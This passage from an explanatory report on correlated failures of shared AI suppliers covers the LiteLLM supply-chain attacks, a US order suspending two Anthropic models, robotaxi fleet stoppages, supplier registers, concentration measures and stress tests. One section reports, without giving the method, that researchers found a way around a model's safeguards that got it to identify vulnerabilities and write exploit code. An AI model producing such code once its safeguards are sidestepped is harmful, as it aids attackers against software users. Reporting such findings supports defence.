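Withdrawing a bad update quickly therefore doesn't guarantee a quick recovery. In the 200-hospital example, restoring the previous version of the model cut the cost of a joint failure from £200 million to £130 million per hospital. That saving is possible only if the hospitals' computers can still receive the previous version.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) lists the company's remedies, which include checking the number of inputs and releasing update files to customers in stages.

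### LiteLLM, March and October 2026

LiteLLM is a free software library that lets a program send requests to many companies' AI models in the same format. Developers install it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public collection of software, 15 to 20 million times a week. Many get it automatically because another package they use depends on it.

The March attack began with another shared tool, Trivy, which scans software for security problems. Attackers had corrupted Trivy, and LiteLLM's developers used it to check their code. The corrupted scanner stole a LiteLLM developer's PyPI credentials, according to LWN. On 24 March the attackers used the credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which searched each computer they ran on for passwords and for the keys to cloud accounts and databases, and sent them to the attackers.

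Accounts of the scale differ considerably:

| Source | Time the malicious versions were available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* | 46 minutes | 47,000 |
| PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |

These download counts don't show how many victims there were, because an automated system may download the same package many times a day and one infected computer may hold credentials for many others. LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check their systems. That period is longer than the one given in any of the three accounts.

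The main protection was "pinning", in which a developer names the exact version to install instead of accepting the latest. Customers running LiteLLM's ready-made Docker image, a package containing the program and everything it needs to run, were safe because the image used pinned versions. PyPI estimated that nearly half of all installations were fetching the latest version automatically. At the normal rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, there would have been about 258,000 in 2 hours 32 minutes, and the 119,000 malicious downloads are 46 per cent of that. FutureSearch found that 2,054 of the 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM (88 per cent) would have accepted a malicious version.

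A mistake in the attackers' code helped to expose them. The code started a new copy of Python, which ran the code again and started another, until a researcher's computer seized up. According to InfoQ (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thought the attack would otherwise have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Anyone who had run a malicious version had to replace every password and key on the computer, because removing the malicious versions did not undo the theft. In August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Because the malware left most systems running, many of the companies may not have noticed this joint failure at the time.

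LiteLLM paused releases for several days and built a new release system with stronger checks. PyPI recommended that developers wait before installing new versions, for example three days, except for urgent security fixes. The delay gives security researchers time to find malicious code. But PyPI also received 13 user reports about the March attack. If everyone waited three days, only researchers and automatic scans could detect malicious code during that time.

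The new release system did not prevent a second attack. On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's own system published another malicious version, which was available on PyPI for about an hour and 40 minutes. It was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). In May, a master key had ended up in a public file. LiteLLM's team spotted the mistake but never cancelled the key, and in October attackers used it to take over the project's accounts.

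Every LiteLLM release needed one engineer to start it and another to approve it. The attackers had stolen access to both engineers' accounts in the same break-in, so the approval added no protection. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed a stricter rule that required approval from an account locked to a particular device.

The Docker images, which had been safe in March, also carried the malicious code in October. An operator who had switched to them because of the first attack would have been exposed to the second. Companies that used LiteLLM's private enterprise releases were not affected.

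### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models, June 2026

A shared model can also become unavailable without any technical fault. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two products that used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defending computer systems.

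On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either product. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's employees. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that less capable models could do the same. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) examined it, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes similar terms.

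The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The programmer Simon Willison, who was sending Fable a short message about once a minute that evening, recorded a normal reply just before 9:58 p.m. and an error at 9:59 p.m. (Willison, 2026). A customer who learned of the order when it arrived would have had about four and a half hours to prepare.

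The error message included instructions to switch to Opus 4.8, an older model that the order did not cover. Many customers could fall back on it, partly because Fable had been available for only three days and few organisations could have come to depend on it. If the order had come after a year, customers would have built more products around Fable, and fewer of them would have had a tested alternative. Anthropic made both models, so a wider order could have removed Opus 4.8 too.

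The European Union was offered Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Legion, a legal technology company with software developers in Canada, sued the US government, arguing that the order had unlawfully disrupted its business, SC Media UK reported.

On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both products on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after an absence that Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) put at 18 days.

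Fable behaved differently when it returned because Anthropic had added a filter. The filter blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also stopped harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and passed them to Opus 4.8. A company that had tested its product with the original Fable would have needed to test it again.

Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to new models for testing. Researchers at the University of Surrey proposed that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had long held that using software remotely is not an export. Few customers would therefore have expected such an order, and any yearly probability they gave it would have been a guess.

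### Whether the AI's own judgement was at fault

In none of the five incidents is a learned model known to have given the same wrong answer at many sites. The shared service around the AI was usually what failed:

| Incident | What stopped working or was corrupted | Part played by the AI's own judgement | Would a different AI model have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | The confirmation service | Cars asked for more checks than the service could handle | Only if it needed fewer checks or used a separate service |
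| Baidu | Not confirmed | Unknown | Unknown |
| CrowdStrike | A conventional security program | None | No, but a different security product would have |
| LiteLLM | The library's releases | None | No, if the program still used LiteLLM to reach it |
| Anthropic | Permission to use the models | A gap in Fable's safeguards prompted the order | Yes, if the order did not cover it |

The Waymo incident is the hardest to classify. By the company's account, the cars correctly detected that the lights were out and were programmed with the rule for crossing. They were poor at determining when they needed help, although the engineers who wrote the confirmation procedure share responsibility for that. Waymo also had an interest in presenting the event as a problem of procedure, and no independent investigation is available for comparison.

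These five incidents cannot show how often AI errors cause joint failures compared with outages and attacks. Reporters notice simultaneous failures because cars block streets and screens go blank, but scattered failures are much easier to overlook. For example, Epic's sepsis model missed cases at the University of Michigan, and finding out how many took a study of more than 38,000 hospital stays.

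The incidents provide evidence about which protections work. Buying AI models from two suppliers would have helped Fable's customers, but it would not have helped a company that reached both models through an infected copy of LiteLLM. An operator that listed only its AI models would have missed the library, the security software and the update channels, the parts that failed in two of the five cases.

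### Why stopping is safe for one car and harmful for a fleet

Engineers design automated vehicles to reach a "minimal risk condition" when they cannot continue safely, and the simplest way to do that is to stop. When only one car has a problem, stopping is usually right. A stationary car with its hazard lights on is much less likely to kill someone than a moving one whose software has misinterpreted a junction. Other drivers can go around it, and someone can come to move it.

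A whole fleet may not have enough help to go round. Suppose that each car in a blackout drives for an average of ten minutes before it needs a confirmation, and that 20 remote staff take 30 seconds over each one. (These figures are invented, as Waymo has not published its own.) The staff can answer 40 requests a minute, which is enough to keep 40 × 10 = 400 cars moving. Any further cars join the queue:

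| Cars in the fleet | Cars moving | Cars stopped | Average stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 286 | 14 | 30 seconds |
| 420 | 400 | 20 | 30 seconds |
| 800 | 400 | 400 | 10 minutes |
| 1,600 | 400 | 1,200 | 30 minutes |

(The table assumes that requests arrive evenly. In practice they would bunch together, and queues would start to form a little below 420 cars.)

A company that tested this procedure with 300 cars would find that it worked well, even in a blackout. With 800 cars, a blackout would leave half the fleet standing still. The company would see no sign of this problem on an ordinary day. If each car normally needs help once in ten hours, 800 cars make about 1.3 requests a minute, which keeps fewer than one of the 20 staff busy on average. The company could fix the problem by doubling its staff or halving the number of requests. Waymo's update takes the second approach.

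Stopped cars also block each other and other traffic. In a hypothetical city with 2,000 junctions, an ambulance can take either of two separate routes, each with 20 junctions. If one stopped car blocks one junction, there is a 1 per cent chance that it is on the first route, and the second route is then certain to be clear. If 100 stopped cars block 100 different junctions, each junction has a 5 per cent chance of being blocked. The chance that a given route is blocked is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, and the chance that both are blocked, so that the ambulance cannot avoid a delay, is about 41 per cent.

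Stopping may still be the right choice for a car that is unsure, because crossing a dark junction without confirmation could kill someone, whereas a traffic jam usually only delays people. The better choice depends on how many other cars have already stopped, which a single car may not know. The company running the fleet does know, and once enough cars have stopped, it can tell the rest to park at the roadside, as Waymo did. This works only if the cars can still drive and receive instructions. If the cars in Wuhan had lost their network connection, Baidu could not have sent them new instructions, and they could have pulled over only if they were already programmed to do so.

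Automatic fallbacks in ordinary software can do similar harm. Many operators run LiteLLM as a central gateway that handles all their requests to AI models, with a monitoring program that restarts the gateway if it stops responding. LiteLLM (2026) described several incidents in April in which a database briefly became unavailable and the gateway froze while trying to reconnect. The monitoring program shut down each frozen copy of the gateway as if it had crashed. Restarting one stuck copy is sensible, but every copy was waiting for the same database, so the restarts turned a short interruption into a complete outage.

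Hospitals that divert ambulances when triage stops are also vulnerable to simultaneous failures, because diversion works only while neighbouring hospitals can take patients. Emergency drills may not reveal this problem, because when one hospital rehearses alone, its neighbours still have room.

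## Surveys and registers of who depends on which supplier

A hospital that plans to divert ambulances when its triage model fails needs to know whether nearby hospitals use the same model. It can ask them which product they bought, but they may not know which model the product uses. Financial regulators have done the most to collect this kind of information. They survey firms about their AI suppliers, and EU law requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts.

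### What the financial surveys measure

For the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked 118 firms to name their three main suppliers of cloud computing, AI models and data. They published a new edition on 26 October 2026, with 196 firms. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the main results:

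| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 58 per cent | 75 per cent | 86 per cent |
| Top three suppliers' share of cloud provision | Somewhat above 73 per cent | 73 per cent | 79 per cent |
| Top three suppliers' share of model provision | 18 per cent | 44 per cent | 54 per cent |
| AI uses or systems that came from outside suppliers | 17 per cent | 33 per cent | 39 per cent |

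The columns are not fully comparable. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that both the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed after 2024, and that most of the detailed results come from only 105 firms. The 2026 figure for models also covers only those that firms reach through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another, so it may leave out models that firms download and run themselves. These changes could partly explain the rise from 44 to 54 per cent, but the much larger rise from 18 per cent in 2022 is harder to explain this way.

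These shares are percentages of the supplier relationships that firms reported, which can make a supplier's reach look smaller than it is. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) counts firms instead, which is the relevant measure for a common-cause failure. It found that 76 per cent of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57 per cent Google's, 35 per cent Anthropic's and 15 per cent DeepSeek's. The percentages add up to 183 because many firms use several suppliers. If these four were the only suppliers, OpenAI would have 42 per cent of the relationships (76/183), but an OpenAI outage would reach 76 per cent of the firms.

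At least 33% of the firms in the Cambridge survey must use both OpenAI and Google, since 76% use OpenAI and 57% use Google. A second supplier is a backup only if the firm can move its work there in time. Lewis Silkin reports that firms in the UK survey rated many of their cloud suppliers as both highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them.

Counting firms also gives the same weight to a chatbot for staff holidays as to a system that blocks fraudulent payments. In 2024, firms rated 62 per cent of their AI uses as low importance and only 16 per cent as high. By 2026, outside suppliers provided 53 per cent of the highly important systems. Ten firms ran 62 per cent of those systems, so a fault affecting only those ten could do more damage than one affecting the other 186.

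The accuracy of firms' answers depends on what they know about their systems. In 2026, 77 per cent of firms relied on deep technical understanding of the AI systems they had built, but only 24 per cent did so for systems they had bought. For the most important bought systems, 81 per cent relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract. A bank that buys a fraud detector will name the company that sold it, which may not be the company that made the model.

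In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the largest economies, found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI adoption and lacked both data and common definitions. A group of industry experts that advises UK regulators wanted a shared picture of firms' relationships with AI suppliers, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). The group also distinguished outages, which can spread trouble within minutes, from correlated errors that build up slowly and may become visible only when someone compares firms. A regulator could use a register of suppliers to identify which firms to compare.

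### Two legal routes to a map

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for information technology services. For services that support critical functions, the register also covers important subcontractors. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the EU's three financial supervisors used these registers to decide which suppliers are critical to the sector. They applied four criteria set out in the law: how much a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are, how far those customers rely on it for critical functions, and how hard the supplier would be to replace.

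In November 2025 the supervisors designated 19 suppliers, which they now oversee directly. FStech's *EU names 19 ‘critical’ tech providers under DORA* lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg among them. No specialist AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, was on the list in early December 2026, according to Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. Marc Andries, who helps run the oversight programme, told Reuters that AI companies were likely to meet the criteria in future and were interested in joining. Suppliers can also apply to be designated, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*.

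The UK Treasury designates "critical third parties", usually on the advice of the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA, which then oversee them jointly. A designated company must manage the risks to its critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) stresses that banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers.

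The Treasury designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as the first critical third parties in July 2026, and added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November. None of the nine is a specialist AI developer, although a parliamentary committee had recommended earlier in the year that the Treasury designate AI providers as well as cloud providers, as Financial Institutions News' *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026) reports.

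Some AI models may fall within these regimes indirectly, because Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell access to models through their clouds. But UK oversight covers only the services that regulators consider systemic, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*, so designating a cloud company does not automatically bring every model it hosts under supervision. Checking that a cloud stays online also does not test whether the models it hosts give correct answers.

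A register of contracts can also miss dependencies on AI. If a vendor downloads a model's published weights and builds a product on them, it may have no service contract with the developer for the register to record. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody in an AI supply chain has complete information. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models, while customers know how they use the models but not where the weaknesses are. Some risks arise only when parts from different companies interact, so the companies could miss them even if they shared everything they knew.

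Incident reports can partly fill the gap by showing which dependencies have caused problems. *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) describes the EU supervisors' first annual report on such failures. The one-third figure covers all information technology, so it does not show how often AI was responsible.

### Health, energy, transport and nuclear power

Other safety-critical sectors have parts of such a map, but they built most of them for other purposes.

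In healthcare, suppliers often hold the best records of which hospitals use their products, but these records can be limited to one product, as with the count of hospitals using Epic's newer sepsis model. The US Food and Drug Administration lists the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised and their makers, but not the hospitals that use them. A regulator who learned of a fault in one device would have to ask its maker who the customers were, and would still not know which other devices contained the same model.

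Road transport has a better system for tracing physical parts. When a US carmaker recalls vehicles, it must tell the safety regulator which models are affected and name the maker of the defective part if that was another company. This helped the regulator trace Takata's faulty airbag inflators through tens of millions of vehicles from many brands. However, the tracing begins only after someone finds a defect. Dependencies are easier to map for robotaxis because every car in a fleet usually runs the same driving software.

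Nuclear operators have pooled evidence on common-cause failures since the 1990s through the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's international data exchange. It covers parts such as pumps, valves and diesel generators, and engineers can use its records to estimate beta factors. A similar exchange for AI would need to record the model and version at each site, because a label such as "triage software" would not show which sites shared a fault.

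North American electricity reliability standards require operators of important control systems to plan for security risks from their suppliers. Each operator makes its own plan, so several operators can judge the same supplier acceptable without knowing how much of the grid depends on it.

A 2023 US executive order required the federal agencies responsible for critical infrastructure, including energy, transport, healthcare and nuclear power, to assess the risks of AI in their sectors. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the results in December 2024. All the assessments described uses of AI, but most did not fully identify the risks. None fully evaluated how serious the risks were, because none combined the size of the possible harm with its probability.

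Without both numbers, an agency could not distinguish the triage model used by 200 hospitals from software that drafts appointment letters. The auditors partly blamed the Department of Homeland Security's guidance and recommended improving it, and the department agreed.

### What expert ratings can add

Where records are missing, researchers can ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants give ratings anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their ratings. Over three rounds, they rated 24 types of AI risk and judged which sectors were most vulnerable to each. For most of the risks, they chose the information, finance and national security sectors.

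That ranking does not show that hospitals or power stations are less exposed to shared faults. The experts judged vulnerability to a wide range of risks, and the five they rated most severe were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. A sector can be very vulnerable to false information even if its organizations share few AI components, or the reverse. Finance also publishes more about its dependence on AI suppliers than most sectors do, so its weaknesses may come to mind more easily.

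The experts also thought that 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations carried on as usual. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies, and note that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across the 10 per cent threshold.

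Agreement among 272 people is also weaker evidence than 272 separate observations. The Delphi method reduces misunderstandings and the influence of prominent individuals, but experts who have read the same papers can share the same mistake. Their ratings are useful for deciding where to collect data first, but finding out whether three hospitals depend on one model requires examining the products themselves.

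### Bills of materials for AI

Software companies already produce bills of materials, or parts lists, so that customers can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI models and datasets. A useful entry for a triage product would list the exact model version, its base model, the training and test data, the software libraries and the cloud service.

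The base model is the hardest of these to check. A developer can publish a fingerprint of a weights file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents and is the same for identical files. But even slight fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the fingerprint, so two products built on one base would look unrelated unless both vendors declared where their models came from. A vendor that uses the model through an API has no file to fingerprint.

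Regulators could check declarations by comparing the products' mistakes. A pair like the Google and Writer models, whose wrong answers almost always matched, would justify an inquiry. This check works better for near-copies than for heavily adapted models, whose mistakes may match much less even when they share a base.

A complete map would also help an attacker find the component that most hospitals share. A regulator could reduce that danger by collecting the lists confidentially and telling each hospital only how many of its neighbours depend on the same components.

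### Measuring concentration

Suppose that five vendors supply triage products to the 200 hospitals. Each product has its own brand, but the vendors' bills of materials show that three of them use the same base model, X:

| Vendor | Hospitals | What is inside the product |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | Model X, fine-tuned on the developer's own service |
| B | 50 | Model X, reached through an API, with B's instructions |
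| C | 40 | Model X, fine-tuned from published weights |
| D | 30 | Model Y |
| E | 20 | A model that E trained from scratch |

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to judge mergers, measures how concentrated a market is. To calculate it, square each supplier's percentage share and add the results. It runs from near zero, for a market of many tiny suppliers, to 10,000 for a monopoly. By vendor, the index is:

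30² + 25² + 20² + 15² + 10² = 2,250

By base model, A, B and C count as one supplier with 75 per cent of the hospitals:

75² + 15² + 10² = 5,950

A register of contracts would give a figure in between. It could link A and B to the developer of model X, because both buy a service from it, but C only downloaded the weights. Model X would then appear to serve 110 hospitals instead of 150:

| What the regulator can see | Hospitals known to share model X | Index | Effective number of independent hospitals |
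|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors' names | None | 2,250 | 4.4 |
| Vendors' contracts | 110 | 3,750 | 2.7 |
| Full bills of materials | 150 | 5,950 | 1.7 |

The last column uses the formula for the effective number of independent sites. Suppose that every base model has the same small chance *p* of a fault each year, that faults in different models are independent, and that a fault disables every hospital using the model. If model *i* serves *nᵢ* of the *N* hospitals, the variance of the number of hospitals that fail is *p*(1 − *p*) × Σ*nᵢ*². If all *N* hospitals failed independently with the same probability, it would be *p*(1 − *p*) × *N*. The effective number is therefore:

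*N*² / Σ*nᵢ*² = 10,000 / index

The variance is 2.6 times as high with three base models as with five, although the average number of failures is the same.

The three products built on model X might not always fail together, because their instructions and fine-tuning differ. The effective number would then be between 1.7 and 4.4.

The index for the same hospitals can differ at each layer of the stack. If A, C and E run their products on one cloud and B and D on another, the first cloud serves 120 hospitals (60%) and the second serves 80 (40%). The index for cloud services is then 60² + 40² = 5,200. A regulator should keep the figures for each layer separate, because averaging them could hide the layer where one failure would reach the most hospitals.

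Published surveys rarely give enough detail to calculate the index. If the top three suppliers have 54 per cent of a market, as in the UK survey of model providers, the index could range from about 970, if the three are equal in size and the rest of the market is split among tiny firms, to about 2,900, if one supplier holds almost all of the 54 per cent. The Bank of England and the FCA could narrow that range by publishing each supplier's share without its name.

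Competition authorities' thresholds are a poor guide to safety. The 2023 US merger guidelines classify a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated because a dominant seller might raise prices. A hospital regulator has other concerns, such as whether the hospitals still working could take the other hospitals' patients. If vendor E's 20 hospitals include every major trauma centre in the region, losing them could do more harm than losing 30 small hospitals, although E has the smallest share in the index. Weighting each hospital by its number of emergency patients would help, but the index still would not measure the size of the loss.

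## Adding up losses with scenarios, stress tests and insurers' models

A regulator can learn from a register of suppliers that 150 hospitals depend on one model, but not how much they could lose together. An analyst estimating that loss has to combine the hospitals' separate risks into a sector total, usually with little evidence of how often the hospitals would fail at the same time.

### The range that dependence leaves open

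In the 200-hospital example, each hospital has a 0.003 chance of failing each year, made up of 0.001 for failing alone and 0.002 for failing with all the others. An assessor who knows only the total, and not how the failures depend on each other, cannot decide whether to keep the model. If every failure were isolated, the expected cost would be 0.003 × £20 million = £60,000 a year, which is less than the model's benefit of £300,000. If every failure were joint, the expected cost would be 0.003 × £200 million = £600,000, which is more than the benefit.

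If a share *s* of a hospital's failures are joint, the expected cost is:

£60,000 + (£540,000 × *s*)

The model breaks even when *s* is 0.44. In the example *s* is 0.67, which gives the £420,000 found earlier.

This is a simple case of the worst-case method. The analyst holds each site's own risk fixed, considers every possible pattern of dependence and calculates the lowest and highest results. If the model saved each hospital £700,000 a year, it would pass under any pattern, so nobody would need to study dependence. It would fail under any pattern if it saved only £50,000.

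The method also limits the chance that many hospitals fail in the same year. On average, 200 × 0.003 = 0.6 hospitals fail each year, so the chance that *k* or more fail in the same year cannot exceed 0.6/*k*. Otherwise those years alone would push the average above 0.6.

| How often the event happens | Most hospitals that could fail in it |
|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | 6 |
| Once in 100 years | 60 |
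| Once in 333 years | 200 |

A regulator who knew only the hospitals' separate risks could not rule out losing 60 of them once a century. Each hospital fails only about once in 333 years, so its own once-a-century loss is zero, and adding up those losses would also give zero.

### Copulas

Statisticians use a copula to describe dependence apart from each site's own risk. They first replace each hospital's loss with its rank among all the losses that hospital could have in a year. A rank of 0.99 means that the year is worse than 99 per cent of years. The copula, *C*, gives the probability that hospital A's rank is at most *u* and hospital B's is at most *v*. The mathematician Abe Sklar proved that the copula and the separate distributions together determine the joint distribution:

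P(A's loss ≤ *a* and B's loss ≤ *b*) = *C*(*F*ₐ(*a*), *F*ᵦ(*b*))

Here *F*ₐ(*a*) is the probability that A's loss is no more than *a*, and *F*ᵦ(*b*) is the same for B.

Each hospital has a 0.997 chance of getting through a year without failing. If the two are independent, the copula multiplies these chances, so both get through with probability 0.994009 and both fail with probability 0.000009. If their ranks always match, the copula takes the smaller of the two chances, which is 0.997 here, so both fail with probability 0.003. This makes joint failure about 333 times as likely, although neither hospital's own risk has changed.

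Banks often use a Gaussian copula to estimate loan losses. In this model, each borrower has a hidden score drawn from a bell curve, and defaults if the score passes a threshold. The scores are correlated, but the model has no tail dependence. A t-copula adds tail dependence by multiplying all the scores in a given year by the same random factor. In the occasional year when that factor is very large, many borrowers have extreme scores at once.

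### What ordinary years can hide

A bank can fit a copula to decades of records and still badly underestimate joint extremes. De Vecchi, Nendel and Streicher (2024), in *Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation Under Dependence Uncertainty*, proved that losses can have very slight overall dependence even when their extremes always occur together. They constructed losses that are independent up to a threshold and always rise together beyond it.

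In their example, a bank has 1,000 borrowers. Each has a 1 per cent chance of defaulting in a year, and the correlation between any two borrowers' defaults is at most 0.1. In 999 years out of 1,000, the borrowers default independently, and an analyst who had seen only those years would estimate the 1-in-1,000-year loss at 20 defaults. In the remaining year all 1,000 default, 50 times that estimate. A bank with 30 years of records would have a 97 per cent chance of never having seen such a year.

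Knowing almost the whole pattern of dependence may not help either. *Hidden Dependence and Aggregate Tail Risk* (De Vecchi, Nendel and Vanduffel, 2026) starts with 500 loans, each with a 1 per cent chance of default, and a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.1 between the hidden scores. The 1-in-1,000-year loss is 41 defaults. The paper then swaps in a t-copula so similar that a bank might struggle to tell the two apart from data. If each model's years are ranked from best to worst, the default counts at the same rank differ by only 1.5 on average.

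The researchers treated any model at least that close to the Gaussian one as plausible. In one such model, all 500 borrowers default together about once in 670 years, so the 1-in-1,000-year loss is 500 defaults, 12 times the Gaussian figure. The expected shortfall for the worst 1 per cent of years rises less, to 3.6 times the Gaussian figure, because it averages the mass default with milder years.

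These are worst cases, not forecasts. It is hard to think of anything short of economic collapse that would make 500 separate borrowers default in the same year, but one bad update could cause simultaneous failures at hospitals that share a triage model. A parts list for each product contains no probabilities, but it is useful here because it helps an analyst identify which joint failures have a possible cause.

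Slight dependence between failures affects the average loss less than the extreme losses. Suppose the correlation between any two hospitals' failures were 0.1, and every joint failure hit all 200. The common fault would occur in about 3 years out of 10,000, the expected cost would be about £114,000 per hospital, and the model would pass the cost-benefit test. But the assessor would have to know that the correlation was 0.1, and could not learn this from records in which the common fault had never occurred.

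### Building a scenario and checking its probability

If the records contain no joint failure, an analyst can model one step by step. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) adapts methods from banking and reliability engineering for this purpose. The analyst splits a process into a chain of events and gives each a range of possible costs or delays, with probabilities. The analyst can link the events with a copula or a Markov chain, which gives the chance of moving from one state, such as "working", to another, such as "under repair". A computer then simulates the process thousands of times, with and without AI, and the analyst compares the average and worst results. Perrier's example is a delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and takes them to customers.

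Where data on the AI system are missing, Perrier uses a "lookalike" distribution from a similar system, such as conventional warehouse robots. The analyst then adds a small probability, ε, of a much worse failure, and experts choose the value of ε. As records build up, the analyst updates the distribution and tests whether it still fits. This works well for ordinary delays, but a few years without an extreme failure provide little evidence about ε.

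Breaking a scenario into steps can make its probability easier to check. Suppose the triage supplier sends out 50 updates a year, 1 in 50 contains a fault that would disable triage everywhere, and the supplier's tests miss 1 in 500 of those faults. The yearly chance of a sector-wide failure is then:

50 × 1/50 × 1/500 = 1/500

Engineers can confirm the first two numbers from the supplier's records, which should show about one disabling fault a year that the tests caught. They can estimate the third by planting faults and counting how many the tests miss. The yearly probability would fall below the break-even point of 0.0014 only if the tests missed fewer than about 1 fault in 700. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting that claim would take about 2,100 planted faults with no misses. Supporting it from the sector's operating record alone would take about 2,100 years without a failure.

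But as with interpretability audits, a detection rate measured on planted faults may not hold for real ones. The calculation also covers only bad updates. Cloud outages and attacks need their own scenarios, and the analyst has to add their probabilities to the one calculated here.

Some steps will depend on expert judgement. Roger Cooke, who worked with Carolyn Kousky on the flood insurance study, developed a way to test it. Experts answer the real questions mixed with some whose answers the analyst already knows, such as how many updates a supplier withdrew last year. For each question, they give a range that they think probably contains the true figure. The analyst then gives more weight to experts whose ranges were narrow but contained the true figure as often as they should. However, an expert who estimates common events well may be poor at estimating rare ones.

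### Stress tests

In a stress test, a regulator describes a severe but plausible event and examines whether organisations could get through it, without needing to estimate its probability. A health regulator could suppose that triage stops at all 200 hospitals for three days, and count the patients who would have nowhere to go. This would test the assumed loss of £200 million per hospital, which matters as much to the decision as the probability does. If the true figure were £100 million, the expected cost would be £220,000 and the model would pass.

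As of early December 2026, no central bank or financial regulator appears to have published results from a stress test designed around AI. The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called for such tests in January, according to BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say*. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, had told the MPs that an AI-specific test of markets would be valuable, Claims Journal's *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount* (2026) reports.

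The MPs accused the regulators of taking a "wait and see" approach. The Bank's deputy governor denied this in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). The Bank was already using scenario analysis and simulations, according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*. It was particularly concerned that AI trading agents might "herd", all selling at once in a crisis and making it worse.

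The Bank is also running a system-wide exercise on private markets, due to finish in 2027. Its hypothetical recession includes a fall in the value of AI companies and a setback to AI development. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that AI was one option for the next such exercise, but the Bank had not decided. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the Bank confirmed in November that it would add threats from advanced AI to its 2027 operational resilience test, which covers cyberattacks and the disruption they cause. It is also preparing an exercise in which financial authorities practise coordinating their response to several cyber incidents at once.

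Suppose a hidden fault in a shared model made many banks' fraud detectors approve the same kind of fraudulent payment. Nothing would stop working, so the regulator would need to test how quickly anyone noticed, as well as how quickly the banks recovered. The Bank of England has reason to run such a test, since its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that AI is deepening the links between financial firms through "common technologies and providers".

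### How insurers track accumulation

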